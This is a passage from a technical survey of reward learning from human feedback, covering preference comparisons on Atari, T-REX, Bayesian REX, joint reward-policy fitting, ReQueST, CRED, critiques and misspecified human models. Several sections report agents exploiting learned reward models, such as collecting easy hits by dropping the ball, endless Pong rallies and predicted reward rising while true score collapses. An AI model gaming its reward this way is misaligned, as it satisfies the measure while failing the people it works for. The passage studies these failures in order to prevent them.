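Christiano and colleagues used clips lasting one or two seconds. A comparison of two whole episodes does not show which moments decided it. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had in earlier work on whole trajectories, for less than ten times the human time. Single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result, while longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that point their time grew in line with the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which time grew in line with length.

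They told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there. The human then only has to recognise good events, while the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which earlier actions lead to them. But people may find it hard to ignore what comes next. Suppose one clip ends as the delivery robot turns towards the dry lane and another ends as it goes straight on. Each shows one step on dry ground, so an owner who follows the instructions should call them equal. An owner who knows about the mud ahead will prefer the turn, and the network will then attach a reward to turning. The regret model of preferences instead assumes that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are.

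Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found signs of this with contractors who had similar instructions. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Their answers created "reward pits" where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements instead of exploring. Potential shaping avoids such traps because the robot loses a square's potential when it leaves. If people approve each time the agent moves closer but subtract nothing when it backs away, it may be able to earn the same approval repeatedly.

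Even perfect answers don't show how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points beats one worth 9 just as it beats one worth nothing, and the network can learn the difference only from pairs that link the values in between. In Seaquest, a submarine game, comparisons did not show how much more collecting divers and bringing them to the surface was worth than shooting enemies. The agent never learned to resurface, partly because the penalty for ending the game was also too small.

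### Going beyond the best demonstration

People can also provide the comparisons before the policy trains. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which starts from a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. IRL usually learns a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which limits the robot to the demonstrator's level. T-REX instead learns a reward that explains the ranking, then trains a policy on it with no further human input.

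Suppose three trainees steer the delivery robot across town. The first takes 10 steps with 6 muddy squares, the second 12 steps with 4, and the third 14 steps with 2. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and each muddy square a further 3, so the returns are −28, −24 and −20, and the owner ranks the third run best and the first worst. A robot that copies the third run still crosses two muddy squares. If it instead learns a reward that penalises mud, which explains the ranking, it can prefer a dry route that none of the trainees took.

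But a reward of +1 for every step fits the ranking just as well, since the better runs were also longer, and a robot that maximised it would drive in circles. Extrapolation works when the person cares about the property that increases along the ranking and more of it is still better beyond the best demonstration, but the ranking alone cannot guarantee either condition.

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on pixels. T-REX therefore cuts snippets from the demonstrations and labels the snippet from the better run as better. In most of the Atari games, this produced 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. Some labels are wrong because bad runs contain good moments. To reduce these errors, Brown and colleagues never paired a late snippet from a worse run with an earlier one from a better run.

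The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and the researchers ranked them by true score. The table compares the best demonstration with the policy from T-REX.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

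T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although each of its scores is the best of three training runs. Brown and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on play much better than any demonstration. Predicted and true returns matched well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, so in those games the policy improved because the learned reward tracked the true one.

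The learned reward failed in different ways in the other three games. In Hero, it extrapolated poorly and the policy scored nothing. In Pong, the network learned to assign higher rewards to long games without a clear winner, which Brown and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The way they built the reward may have contributed. Comparing snippets of equal length does not show whether longer play is good in itself, and the researchers mapped every predicted reward to a value between 0 and 1 before training the policy, so each extra moment of play earned something. In Q\*bert, the learned reward was also a poor guide, but the policy happened to find a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, that lures an enemy off the edge of the board, so a high score does not prove that the learned reward reflects the ranking.

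When crowd workers compared videos of the same demonstrations, their majority answers matched the order given by the true scores for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it tolerated having up to about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order.

### Restoring uncertainty about the reward

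T-REX returns a single reward, so its output doesn't show whether a very different reward would explain the ranking equally well. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior distribution over rewards.

In an Atari game, solving the task again for each candidate reward, as ordinary Bayesian IRL does, would take more than 10 hours on a graphics processor for a single sample. A ranking is cheaper to use, because the learner only has to add up the candidate's rewards along the demonstrations it already has. Bayesian REX makes this faster still by training the network first and then freezing everything except its last layer. The 64 numbers that feed into that layer serve as features, and the reward is a weighted sum again:

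R(s) = w·φ(s)

The learner calculates the feature totals of each demonstration once, so testing a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes. The researchers also trained the network to predict actions, future frames and the time between two frames, and to reconstruct the picture, so that the features would capture more than the ranking.

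The samples give a distribution over the return of any policy. Its 5th percentile is a lower bound on the true return that holds with 95 per cent posterior probability. The table includes policies that do nothing, which the researchers added to see whether the learned reward would favour them. The predictions and the true scores are on different scales.

| Policy | Average prediction | 5th percentile | True score |
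|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider: best of four partly trained policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider: does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout: worst of four partly trained policies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout: best of four partly trained policies | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout: trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout: never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

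In Beam Rider, the policy that does nothing has the highest average predicted return, because better demonstrations lasted longer and an idle player survives until the emulator times out. The problem shows up in the lower bound. But in Breakout, the bound is misleading because it makes the best policy look the riskiest and ranks the idle policy above one that scores some points. Brown and colleagues attribute the first error to the demonstrations, none of which reached the upper layers of bricks, so the posterior left open the possibility that hitting those bricks was bad.

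They then added one run from the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one from the idle policy, ranked below them. The lower bounds changed to 289.1 for the best policy and −13.5 for the idle one, which is the right order. The bound was therefore more useful for finding behaviour to ask about than for judging it. It also accounts for uncertainty only in the weights of the last layer. If the frozen layers don't represent something the human cares about, every sampled reward function omits it too, and the posterior can still show little uncertainty.

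In small gridworlds, ordinary Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX when both were given more than five optimal demonstrations and no human ranking. Ranking adds little when planning takes little computation and the demonstrator is good.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

An untrained agent rarely does anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player must make a long series of precise moves before scoring, so nearly all early clips look equally bad. Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the policy to copy an expert, then improved it by repeatedly letting it act, asking for comparisons of its behaviour and refitting the reward model. While the policy trained, an extra loss term continued to favour the expert's actions.

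The experiments used nine Atari games. A professional game tester supplied three to nine episodes of each, or roughly 12 to 84 minutes of play. The learner received 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons, which would take a person about 9, 4.5, 2.25 or 1.5 hours to answer. A program with access to the game score gave most of the answers.

With about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat copying the demonstrations alone in seven of the nine games. The combination also did much better than comparisons alone in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and in Q\*bert the smallest number of comparisons with demonstrations beat the largest number without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. They hurt performance in Enduro, a racing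 game, because the expert played worse than the trained agents and the policy had to keep imitating the expert.

The researchers also tried creating extra comparisons by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than an early clip of the agent. This helped in the three games that are hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert played badly.

When contractors gave the answers, 5 to 10 per cent of their labels were mistakes, which did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. A larger problem was that the contractors' preferences differed from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about points, so the agent could be rewarded for dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. These preferences count as errors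 only if the learner is meant to recover the game's reward rather than the contractors'.

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when the human stops giving feedback. They froze the reward network from a successful run and trained a new policy on it. This did not help significantly in any game, although a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour to which the network wrongly assigned high reward. During normal training, a human would soon see such behaviour in the clips and rank it lower. Christiano and colleagues had found the same problem in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

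T-REX has the same weakness because its ranking is complete before the policy starts to train. Continued feedback is a reasonable safeguard, but it corrects only the errors a person can notice in a clip. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary exploitation of the reward model even with continued feedback when labels were noisy.

The query counts from 2017 and 2018 are not estimates of how many queries a reward network needs in 2026, because the networks used then had to learn to interpret the screen as well as the preferences. When Ibarz and colleagues started from layers already trained on photographs, they needed slightly fewer comparisons in a few games.

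### Fitting the reward and the policy together

In the basic version of that method, demonstrations shape the policy and comparisons shape the reward. But demonstrations are evidence about the reward too, as the rest of IRL assumes. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for the parameters θ of a reward network that maximise

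w₁ × [log-probability of the demonstrations under π_θ] + [log-probability of the comparisons under R_θ]

where π_θ is the best policy for the reward R_θ, after a penalty for moving too far from an initial policy. The weight w₁ sets how much the demonstrations count. With w₁ = 0, the method fits the reward to the comparisons alone.

The learner alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current reward, and then changes the reward in the direction

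w₁ × [gradient of R(demonstration) − R(policy's own trajectory)] + [gradient of the comparison term]

The first part raises the reward for the expert's behaviour and lowers the reward for the policy's, as MEReQ does with a supervisor's takeovers. The second part is the update from the puddle example. Li and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches a stationary point, where small changes to θ no longer help, but which may not be the best solution.

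The usual procedure for training language models first copies demonstrations, then fits a reward to comparisons, and finally trains the copied policy on that reward. Li and colleagues use a small example to show why this can waste data. Suppose two options are equally good, 100 demonstrations split 50 to 50, and 10 comparisons happen to favour the first option 6 to 4. The joint method pools the evidence and chooses the first option with probability 56/110, or 0.51. The staged method starts from 0.5 and then applies the reward from the comparisons in full, which gives 0.6, the same result as using the comparisons alone.

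Training in stages can also count the same preference twice. If demonstrations and comparisons both favour the first option by 60 to 40, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, and the staged policy chooses that option 69 per cent of the time. The joint method still chooses it 60 per cent of the time, which is an advantage if the aim is to reproduce how often people choose each option, but less clearly so if the aim is to pick the better one.

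Li and colleagues compared the joint and staged methods on three simulated walking and running robots, using 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences. The joint method reached higher returns on all three, even though it started from a random policy and the staged method started from one that imitated the demonstrations. The preferences covered only poor and middling behaviour, so the staged method learned its reward without examples of the best behaviour. It failed to improve on its starting policy, although T-REX had extrapolated from such data in similar tasks.

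They also tested language models with 1 billion parameters. With 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the joint method scored 1.17 and the staged one 0.71. Doubling the comparisons raised the staged score to 0.90, still below the joint method's score with half as many. These scores came from another reward model. The "demonstrations" were preferred responses from a comparison dataset, not responses written separately by experts. With 7 billion parameters, the joint method averaged 64.8 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 63.2 per cent for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward network.

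The robot experiments used no human answers. Instead, the researchers saved an agent at different stages of its training and based the preferences on how well it performed at each stage. A person who took three to five seconds per comparison would need between 17 and 28 hours to answer 20,000 of them, so these results show how to get more from a large dataset but don't show how to learn from a small one.

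## Asking a human to judge hypothetical behaviour

In the Atari experiments, people compared clips of the agent's past behaviour. If the delivery robot learned this way beside a canal, it would have to drive into the water before its owner could mark that as a mistake. It might also work for months before a child ran out in front of it, and until then the owner could not say how it should react. A learner can avoid both problems by generating a hypothetical trajectory, which the robot has not carried out, and asking the human to judge it. Some methods for choosing comparisons already do this, but they start from a known model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. A robot without such a model has to learn one before it can generate realistic hypothetical trajectories.

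### Searching for behaviour worth labelling

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method for a learner that does not know the reward, the dynamics of its environment or which states are unsafe. They call it ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It works as follows:

1. The learner collects trajectories without a human, for example by acting at random, and trains a generative model that gives the probability P(ξ) of any trajectory ξ.
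2. It uses the model to create trajectories that would be informative to label.
3. The human labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks train on all the labels so far, each predicting the label of a step. The learner then returns to step 2, until the human is satisfied with the networks' predictions.

The robot then plans its actions using the learned model and the predicted rewards. In one task, a good step is worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the networks' average prediction is 70 per cent good, 20 per cent neutral and 10 per cent unsafe, the predicted reward is 0.7 − 1, or −0.3, so even a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe makes the step worse than a neutral one.

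Ideally, the learner would create the trajectory whose labels should most improve the robot's later performance. That trajectory is too hard to compute when states are continuous or consist of images, so ReQueST uses four simpler scores and creates one trajectory for each.

| What the learner searches for | Why a label helps | Example in a car-racing game |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | It corrects behaviour that the networks wrongly rate highly | Driving down the road and round a bend |
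| Low predicted reward | It adds examples of unsafe states, which are otherwise rare | Leaving the road as quickly as possible |
| Disagreement between the networks | It settles cases where their predictions differ | Driving to the edge of the road and slowing down |
| Novelty | It covers behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | Standing still |

Searching for behaviour with high predicted reward addresses the problem that Ibarz and colleagues found with frozen reward networks. The learner uses its model to search for wrongly rewarded behaviour, so the human can correct the reward networks before the robot acts on them.

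The disagreement score measures how far each network's prediction is from the average. If two of four networks give a step a probability of 1 of being good and the other two give it a probability of 1 of being unsafe, the score is 1 bit. If all four give each label a probability of one half, the score is 0, because their predictions are identical, even though each is uncertain. For a single step, the score equals the expected information gain about which network is right, assuming each is equally likely to be right.

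### What it learned in simulation

In the simplest sequential task, an agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. During training it starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but in the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to go round the trap to reach the goal. A program with access to the true reward gave the labels. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could only get labels for behaviour the agent had carried out in training. In one, the agent followed its best policy so far, and in the other it acted at random. ReQueST's networks recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two methods recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

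The labels also corrected a mistake about the goal. The initial demonstrations contained neutral states in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, so the networks predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The first trajectories with high predicted reward therefore ended in the far corner, where the program labelled them neutral. After a few more queries, the trajectories with high predicted reward ended inside the goal and those with low predicted reward ended inside the trap. The networks' predictions then differed from each other mainly near the boundaries of the two regions.

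This task suited the method unusually well. Reddy and colleagues supplied the dynamics instead of having the learner discover them, and they let a hypothetical step jump from the start to any point in the square, although the real agent could move only a hundredth of the square's width per step. Each query therefore amounted to requesting the label of a single point in the square. They describe the set-up as a sanity check.

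ReQueST was also tested on handwritten digits and on the car-racing game, which the learner sees as images. In the digit task, the real images available for training showed only 5 to 9, while the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST could generate the missing digits because its generative model had been trained on all ten. In the car-racing game, training and test had the same starting conditions, but ReQueST still did better because the other methods rarely took the car off the road and so had few unsafe examples. Across the three tasks, its final performance was at least twice that of the alternatives.

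When the researchers tested the digit and navigation rewards under the training conditions, however, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Its advantage in these tasks came from covering situations that did not arise in the training environment.

Using the four scores also worked better than sampling from the generative model at random, although the usefulness of each score varied. Removing the disagreement score hurt performance most clearly in navigation, and removing the score for low predicted reward hurt most in the car-racing game. The novelty score helped the digit classifier at first, but later led to wasted queries on near-copies of the same digits.

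The number of labels a person gives depends on the length of the trajectories. A round of four hypothetical trajectories takes 4 labels in the navigation task, where each trajectory is a single step, but 200 in the car-racing game, where each has 50 steps. Car racing would therefore take a person far more work, unless they could label several steps at once.

### When the generated behaviour looks wrong

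An optimiser that is free to change every frame of a video can find one that scores highly and shows nothing a person would recognise. ReQueST limits this by maximising

J(ξ) + λ log P(ξ)

where J is one of the four scores and λ sets how much realism counts. With λ = 0, the learner looks only for informative trajectories. With the strictest setting, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, every state must follow from the previous one according to the learned dynamics.

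The best value of λ depended on the task. Navigation needed λ = 0, because a realistic step from the training start could not reach the trap. An intermediate value worked best for the digits, and the strictest setting worked best for the car-racing game. With λ = 0 in that game, the search for novelty sent the car towards the white void beyond the edge of the map. Even when λ was high, the optimiser at first produced incomprehensible videos. The researchers fixed this by starting each video from a real frame and limiting how the optimiser could choose the frames that followed.

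A person who cannot tell what a clip shows can only guess, and the networks then train on the guess. These experiments involved no people, so they cannot show how much distortion a person would tolerate. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested this with contractors. The agent saw a 3D arena in first person and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

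Random exploration would have led to many falls, so 20 contractors explored the arena instead and tried to stay on it. This took 160 person-hours and produced about 10 million frames. To keep the generated clips coherent, the researchers trained the model to predict many steps ahead. A contractor then watched each 50-frame clip and drew a curve with the mouse to show what the reward should be at every moment, from −1 to 1. The first 500 sketches covered clips of random actions, and another 200 covered clips with especially high or low predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues report 10 person-hours for the sketches, although 700 sketches would take 17.5 hours at their estimate of 90 seconds each.

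The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent, which has to fall off the edge to learn to avoid it. Most of the remaining falls were the contractors' own. When the researchers discarded every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before. The model therefore did not need recordings of falls, probably because a person can recognise the danger from a clip of the agent approaching the edge.

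The agent ate two of the three apples on average, but it did not learn from human judgements alone. The contractors were told to base the curve on the distance to the nearest apple, which makes standing beside an apple the best strategy, so the researchers programmed a bonus of 100 for eating one. The method also moved most of the human work to an earlier stage, with 16 hours of exploration for every hour of judging. The exploration is easier to justify if the same model can be used for many tasks, as Reddy and colleagues suggest.

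### Asking what would happen under each reward

ReQueST searches for trajectories one at a time, whereas *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs for a human to compare, starting from candidate rewards. Its learner keeps a posterior over reward weights and works out what the robot would do if each of several candidates were the true reward. These counterfactual trajectories differ in ways that matter to the choice between the candidates.

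The learner samples weight vectors from the posterior and keeps a subset that point in very different directions. It computes the best trajectory for each, calculates the expected information gain for every pair of trajectories, and keeps the pair with the highest. It then repeats this in other imagined environments. Since testing every environment would take too long, a Gaussian process predicts how informative the untested ones would be, and the learner next tries one where the prediction is high, uncertain or both. The human sees only the most informative pair found across the tested environments.

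As with demonstrations, changing the environment can separate rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the dry lane at the first fork took nine steps instead of seven. With rewards A and B from the worked example, the muddy lane would return −8 under A and −6 under B, and the dry lane would return −9 under both. The robot would take the muddy lane under either reward, so the learner would have no pair of different behaviours to show the human. If the learner simulates a dry lane two steps shorter, A leads to the dry lane and B to the muddy one, and comparing them gains 0.16 bits with β = 1. If it can also lengthen both lanes and add mud, it may produce the longer fork, where the comparison gains 0.72 bits.

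This approach can overlook useful questions. On the street with the nine-step dry lane, asking the human to compare the two lanes would still give the learner 0.07 bits of information, because the muddy lane is better by 3 under B but only by 1 under A. However, if A and B are the only candidate rewards, the learner never generates the dry lane, because it isn't the best choice under either.

Tung and colleagues tested the method with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. They measured the correlation between true and learned rewards, where 1 is a perfect match.

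- In a moon-landing game where the learner could change the wind, the correlation passed 0.95 within 4 comparisons and ended at 0.998.
- For a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, where the learner could move the objects, it passed 0.95 within 10 comparisons and ended at 0.979.
- For a delivery robot on a real street map, where the learner could change the road surfaces, learning took about 16 comparisons and the correlation ended at 0.906.

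Removing either the counterfactual trajectories or the choice of environment slowed learning or reduced the final correlation. Choosing environments at random was also worse, except that random paths through random environments did about as well or better on the street map. This was partly because those paths did not have to reach the goal and so covered more combinations of features.

The user study suggests why such paths are a poor choice for people. In the table and street tasks, 25 participants compared six pairs of trajectories, drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene. The results table gives the medians for CRED, for random paths in random environments, and for a method that follows its posterior mean reward with some random variation.

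| Measure | CRED | Random paths and environments | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the target reward, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its lead in correlation over random paths in the table task. As in the study of pushes on a robot arm, participants were teaching a preference that the researchers had given them, such as avoiding asphalt. The instructions described this preference in words, while the target reward had exact weights, including −5 for asphalt and −2 for grass. How people interpreted the instructions may therefore partly explain why the correlations weren't higher.

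CRED's main practical weakness is the amount of computation it needs, because the learner has to solve the planning problem for several rewards in every environment it considers. Tung and colleagues suggest evaluating environments in parallel to reduce the wait.

### Choosing between reward functions

A learner can also show a designer several hypothetical reward functions and ask which would lead to the best behaviour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward function for an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights until the assistant buys the flight she wants, a nonstop one for $7. The assistant has never wrongly chosen an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and it later buys one.

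Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. She probably chose weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment where she tested them. The learner models her decision as a reward-rational choice in which each reward function represents the behaviour it would cause in that environment.

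The learner can infer from Alice's weights that the $7 flight was the best one available, but not how she would rank the others. Mindermann and colleagues therefore restrict her options. In their example, the learner offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice would prefer the nonstop flight to either, but she picks the reward function that leads to the daytime flight, which shows that avoiding a night in the air is worth the higher price to her.

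Small sets of options can reveal more in the long run because they allow comparisons between inferior options, including comparisons that CRED would not generate. If Alice makes no mistakes, the learner finds out only her favourite when she picks the best of four reward functions, but it can eventually find her full ranking if she compares them in pairs.

The experiments used a program in place of Alice and asked it 20 questions in each run. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features, and the other was to navigate a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Larger sets of options did better on the first question, but after as few as five questions, small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Options chosen by information gain gave substantially better results than random options. Building each set one option at a time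 worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets.

Two reward functions can differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which is better. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also designed feature queries, in which the learner fixes most of the weights and the human sets the rest. They imagine the human moving a slider and watching the behaviour change. Having the learner choose both the free feature and the values of the fixed weights worked best, and took a few seconds per question on a graphics processor. A later extension, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), used only choices between complete reward functions because of performance problems with feature queries.

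The reward functions offered to the designer can be simpler than the true one, because the system learns from the behaviour they produce. In one experiment, choices between weighted sums of features were enough to infer a reward with hundreds of interactions between features. The method still depends on a designer who can examine each option's behaviour and judge it correctly, and no designer took part in the tests.

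### Marking the good and bad parts

Someone who watches a hypothetical delivery may like the route but not the way the robot crosses the road. A comparison or an overall verdict would not show this. As an alternative to action queries, Cui and Niekum proposed critiques, in which the person marks the good and bad segments separately. They call their method Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC) and suggest it would suit a robot that gets into trouble and contacts a remote call centre, where staff could judge its behaviour but not demonstrate the task.

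The learner treats every step in a good segment as an optimal action and every step in a bad segment as a suboptimal one, so a person can label eight actions by marking one or two boundaries. The likelihood of a good step is the Boltzmann probability of choosing that action, as it is for the answer to an action query, and the likelihood of a bad step is 1 minus that probability. The learner multiplies these likelihoods over all the steps to update the posterior. Marking an action as bad usually gives the learner less information than naming the right action. At a fork with two lanes, rejecting one is the same as recommending the other, but if the robot can move in eight directions, rejecting one leaves seven.

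The probability that a person would choose an action can differ from the probability that a critic would approve of it. If two actions are equally good, a perfect critic approves of both, but the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of at most one half. A single approval therefore counts against any reward under which the actions tie. Later approval of the other action largely corrects this, because a reward that strongly favours one action makes approval of the other very unlikely.

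To choose a trajectory, ARC samples rewards from the posterior and generates the behaviour that would be optimal under each, much as CRED does. Cui and Niekum considered building trajectories one informative action at a time, but the robot might then move back and forth in ways that people would struggle to judge. For each step of a candidate trajectory, ARC estimates how much a good or bad label would change the posterior and weights each change by how likely that label is. It assumes the earlier steps received their expected labels. Since later estimates depend on more of these guesses, each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before.

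The experiments compared ARC with the uncertainty rule of Lopes and colleagues in 8 × 8 grids. In each round, a simulated expert either critiqued one trajectory of eight steps or named the best action in eight separate states. After 4 rounds, ARC's loss was about halfway between those of the uncertainty rule and random trajectories. After 12, its loss was nearly as low as the uncertainty rule's, and lower in the grids with fewer features. In a task about where to put an object on a table, ARC did better than the uncertainty rule after five rounds. One reason is that several actions were equally good in some states of that task, and an expert who names only one action doesn't reveal the others.

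ARC also did better for the same amount of labelling effort, but this result depends on how Cui and Niekum measured effort. They counted each segment boundary and each action as one unit, and a typical critique had only two or three segments. However, a person has to check all eight steps to find the boundaries, and the measure leaves out the time spent watching. Incorrect labels increased the loss, although a lower β reduced this effect when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. All the critics in these experiments were simulated, and Cui and Niekum planned a user study to find out how well people can critique a robot.

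Computing ARC's queries is slow because the learner samples two new posteriors for every step of every candidate trajectory, and each sample requires it to solve the task again. In their work on value-at-risk, Brown and colleagues tried a faster way to choose trajectories for critique, ActiveVaR, which finds the starting state where the learner's policy risks the largest loss and shows what that policy would do from there. The table gives the time per iteration in 8 × 8 grids with 48 features.

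| How the learner chose the trajectory | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|
| ARC | 865.7 |
| ActiveVaR | 0.0101 |
| The current policy from a random start | 0.0015 |

ARC still learned more from each critique, but someone using it would wait more than 14 minutes for each question. The paper's conclusion gives the saving as three orders of magnitude, but these times differ by a factor of about 86,000. The times probably cover only choosing the trajectory, since even the random-start method needs an up-to-date policy, and estimating the posterior for that policy would take much longer than 0.0015 seconds. ActiveVaR did only slightly better than random starts in these grids, where nearly every state was informative. Its lead was much larger when only a few starting states were informative.

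### Counterfactuals that explain a reward to people

Researchers also use counterfactual trajectories to help people understand a reward function that a machine has already learned. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024), a person sees two trajectories that start from the same state, along with the average reward the function gives each. For example, if a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the person may conclude that the function penalises swerving. The person does not say which trajectory they prefer, so the learner receives no new evidence about what they want. If the explanation reveals a mistake in the function, they can correct it with new demonstrations or feedback.

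Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network, standing in for a person, on 800 explanations of one reward function and then had it predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so it learned only part of the function. The most useful explanations tended to be pairs of trajectories with very different rewards. Different explanations might be more useful to people, since a network can compare dozens of features at once.

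Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) tested people's understanding directly in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the robot gives the demonstrations and the human infers the reward. A delivery robot might first take two extra steps to avoid some mud, which shows that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is. If the person now expects the robot to avoid mud at any cost, it can show itself driving through mud where a detour would take four extra steps. The robot chooses this demonstration by modelling the person's current beliefs and finding a case where they would predict the wrong path.

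In an online study with 216 participants, Lee and colleagues compared this method with one that ignored people's expectations. Participants watched demonstrations in three simple games and then predicted the robot's best path in new situations. Modelling their expectations raised the share of correct predictions from 37 to 44 per cent on hard tests but lowered it from 90 to 83 per cent on easy ones. The overall difference was not significant, and participants found the method's demonstrations more mentally demanding. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have contradicted people's expectations too strongly to follow easily.

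## When the assumed model of the human is wrong

Most of the simulated people in these experiments matched the learner's model of them, because the same formula was used to generate their answers and to interpret them. Real owners may make more mistakes than the formula allows for, overlook a route, or care about something the robot doesn't measure. The learner still updates its posterior as if the formula were right, so it may become more confident while its estimate moves away from the true reward.

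### Trusting the human too much

Suppose the owner's true reward at the first fork is A, and they answer with β = 1, so they pick the wrong lane 27 per cent of the time. The learner starts with A and B equally likely and stops asking once either reaches a probability of 0.95. If it correctly assumes β = 1, it asks until the owner has picked one lane three more times than the other. This takes about six questions on average and ends with the wrong reward 4.7 per cent of the time.

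If the learner assumes β = 5, it stops querying after one answer. When that answer is a mistake, the learner gives reward B a probability of 99.3 per cent. Such mistakes happen 27 per cent of the time, not 0.7 per cent as the assumed model predicts.

Using one β for every kind of feedback can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the owner steers badly with a joystick (β = 0.5) but compares pictures of routes reliably (β = 3). They steer into the muddy lane twice by mistake, then say they prefer the dry one. With the correct values of β, the probability of A is 0.88. With β = 1 for both, the two slips outweigh the comparison and the probability of A is 0.27.

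In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. They first gave the human a known reward to pursue, then chose the β that made the human's feedback most probable. If an owner who was told to follow reward A chose the dry lane in eight of ten trials at the first fork, the estimate would be ln(8/2), or 1.39.

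In simulated grids, 20 calibration answers brought the regret close to that of a learner given the true β. Assuming a default of β = 1 did much worse when the human was noisier than this value implies. Underestimating β did much less harm than overestimating it, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

Part of their theoretical support for this advice is wrong. They claim that if the human never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. An owner with reward A always picks the dry lane, but for any finite β above zero, a reward with a heavier mud penalty makes that choice more probable than A does. A low β can therefore distort the weights even when the robot still behaves well. Their simulations also showed a larger error in the reward but little extra regret.

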